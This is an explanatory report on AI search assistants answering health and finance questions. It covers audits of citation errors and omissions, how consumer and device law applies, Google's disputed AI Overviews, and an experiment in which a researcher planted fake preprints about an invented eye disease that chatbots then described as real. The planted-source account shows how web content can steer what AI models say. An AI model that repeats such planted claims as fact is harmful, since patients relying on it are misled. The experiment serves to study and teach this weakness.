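# Search-grounded AI advice on health and money under consumer protection law

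## How assistants answer from the web, and what consumer law asks of them

A search-grounded assistant is an AI system that retrieves web pages for a question and writes its answer from them, usually with links. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, as do Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Google's Gemini. Google also places an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results, so many people read these answers without choosing to use an assistant. They ask what to do about a missed dose, which tablets are safe together, whether to move a pension or how to get out of debt, and a wrong answer can injure someone or cost them money.

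Consumer protection law governs how businesses treat the people who buy from them or use their services. Legislators and judges developed most of it with shops, advertisers, brokers, doctors and publishers in mind. The company behind an assistant resembles several of these at once. It publishes text, as a newspaper does, and helps people find other people's web pages, as a search engine does. Its text also often reads like a professional's advice to one client. Who pays for a mistake depends heavily on which of these comparisons a court or regulator accepts.

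### How many people rely on the answers

In November 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? published a September survey of 4,189 UK adults. About half (51%) used AI to search the web. About one in five (19%) said they always or often relied on it for medical advice, and one in six (17%) for financial advice. It is not quite clear whether these last two figures are shares of everyone surveyed or only of AI users. The press release attaches the 17% to "people surveyed", while Laughlin's companion article, *Can you trust AI?*, gives the same fractions straight after a figure for AI users. If AI users are the base, the finance figure falls to roughly 9% of all adults.

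The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has a figure with a clearer base. In its *AI Consumer Research*, 16% of 5,026 bank account holders said in April 2026 that they used AI for at least one personal finance task. Use was highest in areas where people have traditionally paid for expertise. Around a third of those shopping for pensions or investments had used AI, as had nearly half of the small group looking for debt advice. A Lloyds Bank study, cited in *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* by Which?, reported that 53% of UK adults used AI to help with savings. The gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. The questions probably differed, so someone who once asked a chatbot to explain an interest rate may count in one survey and not in the other.

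American surveys point to heavier use for health. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 34% said in June 2026 that they ever used chatbots for health reasons, and 22% that they did so for information about treatments. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports that among adults who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 46% had asked about the side effects of medication, and 14% said an answer had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. Raynes and Maese project that 14% to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that only a quarter of adults have ever used AI for health. 14% of that quarter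 is nearer nine million. On money, Kemp's *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* reports that 18% of Americans who sought financial guidance in the past year used AI for it, which is about one in seven of all adults. The share was 21% among people under financial stress and 15% among the financially comfortable.

Of the FCA's respondents who had used AI while shopping for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, said they compared its advice with other sources, and a quarter or fewer said they simply followed it. But Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, cite research on behaviour finding that people who see an AI Overview click fewer ordinary links and rarely compare the summary with its sources.

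### From question to answer

Someone who forgot last night's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, might ask an assistant whether to take two tablets today. Someone in Glasgow who owes £8,000 on credit cards might ask how to apply for a debt relief order. The second question contains a false premise that a good answer would correct, because debt relief orders exist in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but Scotland has a different procedure.

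The assistant first writes search queries. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, the system typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. The queries can include details from saved memories and a rough location inferred from the user's internet address. Google's guide for website owners describes a similar step, called "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries and runs them together. For example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might produce separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

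Many errors can arise before the system retrieves any pages. If the Glasgow question turns into searches for the eligibility rules and cost of a debt relief order, every result will concern a procedure that this person cannot use. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on questions with false assumptions about health, science and general knowledge. The models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of these assumptions, only slightly better than models without the extra reasoning. Which? included a false premise in its own test by asking how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error.

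Assistants can also apply the wrong country's rules when the question has no false premise. In a test that Which? published in July 2026, researchers asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, which is American practice. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveller who trusted the answer could fail to declare a condition and later have a claim voided. Laughlin found that the tools also often missed differences between regions within the UK.

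The assistant then retrieves and ranks pages. Google draws pages for its AI features from its ordinary search index, using its core ranking systems. A page must be eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract that a search tool returns before anyone opens the page. OpenAI says it ranks results on several factors meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and a site must allow OpenAI's crawler to be eligible.

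Google's AI Overviews draw on the same index as its ordinary search but often cite different pages. In September 2026 Agnoli and colleagues ran 3,611 health questions through Google and compared the pages cited in each AI Overview with the top five ordinary results. The Overviews cited 44.4% of those top results. They cited commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline more often, and government and academic sources such as the National Health Service and the Cleveland Clinic less often. The pages they cited also scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. The criteria include named authors, dates and disclosed funding, so a page with a low score is harder to trust but may still be correct.

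In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined a wider sample of 761,495 citations from ten models answering questions from 28 online expert communities. They judged that 27.1% came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of all citations, official institutions 17.5% and research 8.8%. For most models, the rate of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high on subjects where bad information can damage someone's health or finances as on other subjects.

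A good source in the results helps only if the model reads it. Search tools return a list of titles and snippets, and the model can either open a page or write its answer from the list alone. One deployed model wrote from the list alone in 53.6% of the search episodes examined in *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026). For warfarin, the most important sentence is the warning not to double the dose, and a two-line snippet may well leave it out.

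Then the model composes the answer, blending the retrieved text with what it learned in training. The finished prose does not show where each sentence came from. At this stage the model can misreport even a good source. Seo and colleagues found that 30.6% of citing sentences failed to reflect the linked page, with a range from 12.3% to 44.9% across models. In most of these cases, the page did not contain the claim. The models that chose the best sources were often not the ones that reported them best. GPT-5 drew only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but misreported 42.3%, while a Claude Haiku model drew 30.1% from unsuitable sources but misreported 12.3%. Both models are old by now, but an audit published only months ago by Agnoli and colleagues found much the same weakness in Google's summaries. After correcting for errors in their automated checker, they estimated that the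 cited page supported 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview said to keep the child awake, an instruction that none of the cited pages gave.

An answer can also report its sources faithfully and leave out what the reader most needs. Agnoli and colleagues scored the Overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, such as a penalty for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, which covers caveats, next steps and warning signs. The low completeness score is partly due to the format, since Overviews average under 300 words and the physicians wanted a lot of information. Harmful content is harder to excuse by length. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific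 inaccurate or dangerous claim, 22.2% of the Overviews made it.

Last, the system attaches links. OpenAI warns that citations can be "incomplete, outdated, or incorrect" and advises users to open the source. But 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation, and Overviews with no sources at all were more common on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). A well-supported statement can also be wrong, because a model can accurately repeat a page that is wrong, and a true statement can appear beside a link that does not support it. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between how well the links supported an Overview and how accurate it was when judged by physicians' criteria.

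### How small error rates add up

The following calculation is illustrative. The rates are invented, chosen to look respectable one at a time.

| Step | Assumed success | Answers still sound |
|---|---|---|
| The queries keep the facts that matter | 95% | 95.0% |
| A suitable page comes back | 90% | 85.5% |
| The model reads the relevant passage | 95% | 81.2% |
| The answer reports it correctly | 90% | 73.1% |
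| The answer adds the needed caveat or correction | 90% | 65.8% |

Each step fails at most one time in ten, but about a third of the answers go wrong at one or more steps. Perfecting any single step helps only modestly. Flawless retrieval would raise the share of answers with no errors to only 73.1%, whereas halving the error rate at every step would raise it to about 81.5%.

Multiplying like this assumes that the failures are independent. The share of sound answers could be as high as 90% if the same hard questions fail at every step, or as low as 60% if no answer fails at more than one step. Data from Seo and colleagues give some support for independence. They scored each citation on whether the source's purpose fitted the question (5.1% failed), whether its type suited the subject (27.1%), and whether the sentence reflected the source (30.6%). If these failures were independent, 0.42%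 of citations would fail on all three criteria and 48% would pass on all three. In the data, 0.42% failed on all three, and the reported shares imply that about 47% passed on all three. However, these figures measure citations, and an answer with one bad citation may still lead the reader to the right decision.

### The legal tools

Five bodies of law can apply to a wrong answer, and they differ most in who can bring the case. Several depend first on whether the answer is the company's own content, for which it is responsible as author, or third-party material that it only helps people find. German courts have begun to rule on this question for AI summaries. It matters in the United States because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over content that someone else provided.

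Bans on unfair or misleading practices are the broadest consumer protection rules. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show a statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their choices. To prove unfairness, it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no wider benefit outweighs. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, but the states have their own versions, many of which let individuals sue. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading practices, meaning commercial statements or omissions likely to lead an average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise make. National authorities enforce it, and in some countries competitors and consumer associations can also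 go to court. Since 2022, member states have also had to give harmed consumers remedies, including compensation. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps nearly the same test. Since April 2025, it has let the Competition and Markets Authority decide for itself that a company broke the rules and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. None of these laws requires proof that the company meant to mislead. They apply most easily to a company that advertises its assistant as dependable on health when it is not. They are harder to apply to a single wrong sentence about warfarin in a free answer, because the European and British tests concern decisions about buying and using products, and the company may be selling nothing to do with warfarin. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that one piece of wrong information given to one customer can be a misleading practice, but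 in that case a Hungarian cable company had misinformed a subscriber about the subscriber's own contract.

To win a negligence claim, the harmed person must show that the company owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people its conduct may foreseeably affect), that it fell short, and that this failure caused their loss. Proving causation means proving what the assistant wrote, which can be difficult when the same question gets a different answer the next day. Courts readily compensate bodily injury, but in England and much of the United States they compensate purely financial loss from careless words only in narrow circumstances, chiefly where the defendant took on responsibility for advising that person and the person reasonably relied on the advice. Companies therefore have a reason to deny taking on that responsibility. OpenAI told Which? that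 ChatGPT "isn't a substitute for a licensed financial adviser", and Microsoft made a similar statement about Copilot. Publishers have fared well under American negligence law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected claims by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, holding that the publisher had no duty to check its authors' facts. An AI company is in a weaker position to use that argument because its own system wrote the answer.

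Under product liability law, an injured person can sue the maker without proving carelessness. In the EU, the claimant must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused damage. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. It lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, and presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial losses from bad pension advice. A larger doubt is whether wrong advice counts as a product defect at all. In 2021 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the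 advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. The American judges in the mushroom case also distinguished a book from the ideas in it. Claimants against AI companies will have to argue that the fault lies in the software's design, such as a system that writes about doses from snippets, and not merely in the words.

Licensing laws are unusual because the enforcer must show that the company carried on an activity reserved for licence holders without a licence, but need not show that its advice was bad. In the United States, state medical boards, prosecutors and attorneys general act against people who practise medicine unlicensed. In the UK, carrying on a regulated financial activity without authorisation is a crime, and the FCA can prosecute or ask a court to stop it. A company's liability therefore depends on whether its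 activity falls inside the regulatory perimeter, which separates activities that need authorisation from those that do not. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* puts general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter and says that tools specifically set up to give financial advice would probably fall inside. People who receive regulated advice are owed certain duties and can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, but those who act on a chatbot's suggestion have neither protection. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents in April 2026 knew that they would have no formal recourse after acting on a general-purpose tool's investment advice. Among those who already used AI for their finances, 41% believed in at least one protection that does not exist. Similarly, whether health software counts as a medical device, and so needs regulatory clearance, depends largely on its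 intended purpose, the use that its maker claims for it.

Advertising rules apply once somebody has paid for, or profits from, what appears in the answer. Readers must be able to recognise an advertisement as one. The EU directive and the British Act both list practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including showing search results without disclosing paid placement, and an enforcer who proves one of these need not show that it influenced anybody. Stricter rules apply to health and money. The EU and the UK forbid advertising prescription medicines to the public, while the United States allows it under the supervision of the Food and Drug Administration. In the UK, an authorised firm must generally issue or approve any financial promotion, meaning an invitation or inducement to invest made in the course of business, and breach is a crime that the FCA can prosecute. For ordinary advertisements,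 anyone in Britain can complain to the Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body that can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot award compensation.

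## Google's AI Overviews on liver tests and cancer diets

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into AI Overviews on medical searches. Reporters ran a range of health queries and sent the summaries to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Several reviewers judged the summaries misleading or wrong. The best-known examples had different problems. One contained a plain error about a cancer test, and another gave dietary advice on which a British charity and some American hospitals seem to differ. The third was a list of numbers that may well have been accurate, which makes it the most awkward example for the law.

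The liver test and pancreatic cancer examples both appeared before the Guardian's article, in the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*. The forum, a membership body for people who produce health information, wrote the report with two charities in May 2025 after a meeting of 70 health organisations. It presented the report to Google that July and later worked with the Guardian on its series, according to the forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. Some of the people judging the summaries therefore worked for organisations that had already complained about them. Half the organisations at the meeting had also lost web traffic, and most of those blamed AI Overviews. This does not make their medical judgments wrong, but examples chosen this way cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

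### What the charities objected to

The plain error came from the search "vaginal cancer symptoms and tests". The Overview listed the Pap test, which looks for cell changes in the cervix so that doctors can prevent cervical cancer. It is not a test for vaginal cancer, so a woman with symptoms and a recent clear result might wrongly conclude that she was safe. When the Eve Appeal, a gynaecological cancer charity, repeated the search, it got different summaries drawn from different sources, according to the Patient Information Forum's *The Eve Appeal shares concerns over Google AI search summaries*. Soon after the investigation, a journalist ran the search for Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'* and found that the summary now made the distinction.

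The pancreatic cancer example is less clear-cut. The Overview advised patients to avoid high-fat foods, which Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called "completely incorrect". Many of these patients lose weight because a damaged pancreas supplies too few enzymes to digest fat, and they need to keep their weight up to be fit for treatment. The charity says many of them need the foods the Overview told them to avoid. Google told Tom's Guide that the summary accurately cited Johns Hopkins University and a patient organisation that in turn cites Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, and that it then distinguished between types of fatty food. Both sides may be relying on real medical advice, since greasy food can cause pain and diarrhoea in people who cannot digest it. But advice for managing that symptom is dangerous when given to all patients, especially those already losing weight.

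Mind, a mental health charity, contributed examples of small wording errors that could mislead patients. One Overview described mania as lasting a week. Doctors generally require symptoms to last at least a week before they diagnose a manic episode, so a person in the second week might wait for it to pass instead of seeking help. The MS Society happened to notice an Overview that presented secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as the stage after primary progressive, when these are separate diagnoses with different treatments. The charity published a web page answering that exact question, and the Overview then changed to the correct answer, which suggests that a single page can be enough to change a summary.

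### How a correct list of numbers misleads

The liver complaint concerned the search "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The Patient Information Forum reported that the ranges in the summary were right only for adult men, and that its references were three American pages and one Indian page.

Suppose that one of those pages gives the normal range for ALT, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, as 7 to 55 units per litre and notes that these figures are typical for adult men. If the summary copies the range but omits the note, a woman whose ALT is 45 would think her result was normal. The American College of Gastroenterology's 2017 guideline puts the upper limit for healthy women between 19 and 25, so her result is nearly twice even the higher figure. If her doctor had asked her to come back, the appointment would now seem unnecessary to her.

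Units cause a different problem. British laboratories report albumin, a protein made by the liver, in grams per litre, but American ones generally use grams per decilitre, so a British result of 40 would be 4.0 in the United States. This probably explains the British Liver Trust's warning, in the forum's report, that the figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of ten. A difference that large is more likely to alarm or confuse readers than to reassure them.

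Even with the right range in the right units, the woman could not tell whether her liver is healthy. Laboratories usually set a range to cover the middle 95% of apparently healthy people, which does not show how many sick people also fall inside it. ALT, for instance, can be normal in people with advanced scarring of the liver. The range also excludes one healthy person in twenty on any single test, and a liver panel contains several tests. With six independent tests, about a quarter of healthy people would have at least one abnormal result. The Trust estimates that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver. These people may worry for nothing, but they will probably see a doctor, whereas someone who is falsely reassured may not.

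Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust made a similar objection in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. She said the Overviews listed the tests in bold, making it easy for readers to miss that the numbers might not apply to their own test, and did not warn that people with normal results can have serious liver disease. An automated check like the one Agnoli and colleagues ran, which compares each statement with its cited page, could pass every number on such a list.

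### Google's reply and the removals

Google first responded that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", that the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that the "vast majority" of Overviews were factual. It later said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That may be true of the liver ranges, but the charity complained mainly about what the summary left out.

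Google also described the accuracy of AI Overviews as "on a par" with featured snippets, the extracts from a single web page that it has long shown at the top of results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this is reassuring. The study ran 1,508 real search queries about pregnancy and baby care. When an Overview and a snippet appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

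By Sunday 11 January Google had removed the Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about "liver function tests". On Tuesday 13 January, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that both searches brought up only ordinary extracts. But "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced summaries when the Guardian tried them. These are plausible searches, because British doctors and laboratories routinely write LFT for liver function test. The trade publication Storyboard18 reported that checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no Overview for the reworded searches either, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. Google does not comment on individual removals, so outsiders cannot tell whether it blocked particular phrases or changed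 how it handles all liver test searches.

About six months had passed since the forum presented its report to Google. The British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change in a statement on 29 January but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading summary. Google has not withdrawn Overviews from health searches more widely. In September 2026, 96.4% of the questions Agnoli and colleagues ran produced an Overview.

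### How often the summaries go wrong

The same audit has the best figures on accuracy. Of the 861 Overviews that underwent a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. On 413 questions about when to seek emergency care, 94.9% of Overviews recommended care with appropriate urgency, which leaves about 21 that did not. Google's "vast majority" claim looks fair on these numbers, but weaker on the 2,065 questions for which physicians had specified an inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid. Of those Overviews, 22.2% made such a claim, as did 28% of the ones that had passed the general check. Even if every other Overview were harmless, the 22.2% would amount to about 13% of all those graded.

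None of these percentages is a simple error rate. An AI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers, although its verdicts matched physicians' slightly better than physicians' verdicts matched one another's. The questions came from a benchmark for chatbots and were longer than ordinary searches. The results still suggest that the liver example is more typical than the Pap test, because missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the Overviews lost and stated errors for 11%.

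Hu and colleagues used human coders for nearly all their judgments and looked for a different kind of omission. They found medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, in only 11% of Overviews. Many questions about babies need no warning, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds, and Overviews could still handle emergencies well.

Two other audits examined the sources behind the answers. Deda (2026), in *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites*, analysed 50,807 German health searches from December 2025 for SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for tracking how often websites appear in AI answers. YouTube was the most cited site, but it received only 4.4% of citations (20,621 of 465,823). Medical channels, such as those run by hospitals, produced 24 of the 25 most cited videos, although those 25 were under 1% of the videos cited. Deda writes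 that YouTube received 3.5 times as many citations as netdoktor.de, a large German health portal, but the study's own counts give 2.7. Deda also reports that 65.55% of citations went to less reliable sources. That figure depends heavily on the study's categories, which class online pharmacies as more reliable and a respected public broadcaster as less reliable.

Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026) ran 900 health searches on Google's American site for *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*. YouTube was the second most cited source. The Overviews' sources overlapped with the ordinary results by 46.2%, close to the 44.4% in the September audit, so it is fairly well established that Overviews draw on different pages from ordinary search. It is less clear how much this affects accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues found only very weak correlations between the credibility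 scores of the cited pages and the physicians' criteria, and on one of the two scales the better-scoring pages went with slightly worse answers, so the number of YouTube links is a poor guide to how many answers are wrong.

### Missing context as a misleading omission

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an omission is misleading only if the average consumer needs the missing information to make an informed decision about a product. A factually correct statement can also mislead if its overall presentation deceives. Courts must allow for limited space, which helps any short format, but the liver summary could have said in one line that its ranges were for adult men and that a normal result does not rule out liver disease. If a practice foreseeably distorts the decisions of people whom illness makes particularly vulnerable, courts assess its effect on an average member of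 that group. On the omission itself, the British Liver Trust has a good case. Pancreatic Cancer UK has a harder one, because Google can point to hospitals that seem to support the advice.

The larger obstacle is that the omission must be part of a commercial practice, meaning conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A free summary could still qualify, because the directive covers digital services, Google earns money from advertising on its results pages, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance applies the directive to services that people receive in exchange for their data. But skipping a liver appointment is a decision about a medical service, which Google does not sell.

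A 2013 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice gives Google a useful precedent. A free German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without the label that national law required, and a competitor sued. The court held that the competitor could not rely on the directive against the publisher, partly because the practice was unlikely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the paper. Google could argue that a faulty liver summary does not affect anyone's decision to use Google. A regulator could reply that the summary is the service, and that people who knew the ranges applied only to men would not have used it to read their own results. The regulator's argument seems stronger when the company writes the text itself, but it would be a new application of the law.

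Google's own claims about Overviews are an easier target for an enforcer. Tom's Guide quotes a March 2025 company blog post which said health Overviews were becoming more "comprehensive" and continued to meet "a high bar for clinical factuality". The post promotes Google's own product, and an enforcer could compare these claims with the Overviews' 21.6% score for completeness. Google would presumably answer that such phrases are too vague to be false.

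American law leads to a similar result. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated half-truths as deceptive, and calling a range "normal" when it is normal only for men looks like a half-truth. The Commission has also acted against free online services. It would still have to show that the omission mattered to a choice about a product or service, and Google would claim the strong constitutional protection that American courts give to speech other than advertising.

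Any of these routes would more easily lead to an order or a fine than to compensation for a patient. A patient would have to prove which summary they saw, and Google could reply that they could have checked the links. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. The Guardian's case fits this description. The OECD lists it as an AI incident in *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), but the charities described possible harm to patients and did not identify anyone who had been harmed. A patient who brought a negligence claim over the liver ranges could at least cite the July 2025 meeting, after which Google could hardly say that nobody had warned it.

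### Why device law mostly stops short of search

Medical device law would deal with several of these problems. The maker of a device must show that it is safe and performs as claimed, and must report serious incidents to the regulator. But in both the UK and the US, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose. UK regulators judge that purpose by the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional material. US regulators can also consider the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it.

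The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, applied the test to language models in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). General-purpose models whose developers make no medical claims are unlikely to qualify as devices. Models that a developer adapts or directs towards medical purposes are likely to qualify. Google Search answers medical and non-medical questions through the same box, and Google does not offer it as a diagnostic tool. One could argue that health-focused improvements and talk of "clinical factuality" direct the Overviews towards medicine. However, a general list of test ranges resembles a page in a reference book, and reference books are not devices. The argument gets stronger when someone types their own ALT result into the same box and asks whether it is normal, because the answer then interprets one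 patient's data.

The MHRA's more recent statements show some unease about relying on what makers intend. Its June 2026 workshop report, *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, acknowledges that the manufacturer's intent does not always determine a language model's output. In July the MHRA published guidance on AI scribes, which turn spoken consultations into written notes and often run on general-purpose models. The law firm Bristows reports that the agency expects makers of these tools to anticipate foreseeable misuse and design against it, even where a product has no medical purpose, and that it considers general disclaimers such as "not for diagnosis" inadequate. If the MHRA applied this reasoning to search, it would expect Google to do more than tell people to consult a doctor. But the guidance concerns scribes, and the 2023 position on general-purpose models still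 favours Google.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise oversees generative AI only where a product meets the legal definition of a device, taking into account its intended use and technological characteristics. Congress has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the exclusion is for software that advises health professionals and lets them review the basis for its recommendations. It would not cover a summary written for patients, so Google's position depends mainly on not intending a medical use. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that a maker cannot escape regulation merely by what it claims about intended use. The paper is discussing ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI markets for understanding test results while asserting that it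 is not a diagnostic tool. The argument is stronger against a product with "health" in its name than against a general search page.

American policy has recently moved towards lighter enforcement. In January 2026 the FDA said it would ease device requirements for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health professional, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks in the paper. The paper is about products that already count as devices, so even strict rules that came out of it would not reach AI Overviews unless the FDA first decided that Google intends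 them for a medical use.

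## The invented disease that chatbots described as real

Most of the pages behind Google's disputed summaries were written to inform people. A planted source, by contrast, is a page that somebody publishes to get search systems or AI models to repeat its false or self-serving content. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted several pages about bixonimania, an eyelid disease she made up. Chatbots soon described the disease as real, and a medical journal later did too.

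Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students, mostly future doctors and psychologists, where chatbots get their information. Developers train models on Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. She wanted to follow one invented word from the web into chatbots' answers, though she expected some kind of filter to stop it.

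### The planted pages

The name "bixonimania" first appeared in mid-March 2024 in a post on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints (papers posted online before peer review) followed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went up on the server Preprints.org on 26 April and described software that could detect the disease from photographs with 92% accuracy. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Skanesson and colleagues, 2024) followed on 6 May and reported a randomised trial in which four weeks of blue light discoloured people's eyelids. The authors are fictitious, and the lead author's full name translates as "lying loser".

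Anyone who read either paper properly would have learned that the disease was invented. The results section of the first includes the words "this entire paper is made up", and its conclusions mention the disease's "fictional nature". The trial in the second paper recruited "fifty made-up individuals". Both papers credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and the first also includes thanks to a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise.

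The abstracts contain no such plain warning. A specialist might notice that they put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red, or that the second mentions skin types Q and Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. Other readers would see an ordinary summary of a condition affecting one person in 90,000. An assistant that answered without opening the page, as Walters and colleagues found one model often did, could have missed all the jokes.

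The first paper also comes close to giving treatment advice. It states that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis and that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an infected eye who tried this could delay proper treatment by two weeks. Osmanovic Thunström says she consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible, and a mild cosmetic complaint was a sensible choice, but some risk remained.

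### What the chatbots and a journal repeated

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes several chatbot answers from April 2024 that Nature had reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others asked only about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

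Osmanovic Thunström also described the symptoms to the chatbot without naming the disease. It first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had rejected these more likely explanations and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with pink eyelids would therefore probably have heard about several real conditions first.

The disease entered the medical literature in November 2024, when the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. In the discussion, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition, linked it to blue light and said research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real,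 since they could now find it in a peer-reviewed article.

*Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, attributes the spread among researchers to their reliance on AI output. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened here. The editor's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), bases the decision to retract on three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, which left the journal without confidence in the article's accuracy or provenance. The article's three authors disagreed with the decision.

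Software that looks for fabricated references might not have caught the problem. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in published papers, typically a plausible invented title attached to the identifier of an unrelated article. But the bixonimania preprints were online under their own titles. A program that checked only whether a reference existed would have passed them, so someone had to read the paper to find the problem.

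Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. Chris Stokel-Walker's report on the experiment appeared in Nature on 7 April. Three days later Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. The server's notice, headed *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), still lists the fictitious authors and gives "fabricated and non-authentic content" as the reason. The server has taken down the first preprint too.

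### What the experiment can establish

The experiment had no control condition. Osmanovic Thunström could have asked the same chatbots about a second invented disease that nobody had written about, and about the same symptoms before she published anything. Without those comparisons, we can't rule out that some of the answers had nothing to do with her pages. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every maker accepted nonsensical questions at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Copilot called the condition "intriguing" and "rare", but it might have said the same about any unfamiliar disease.

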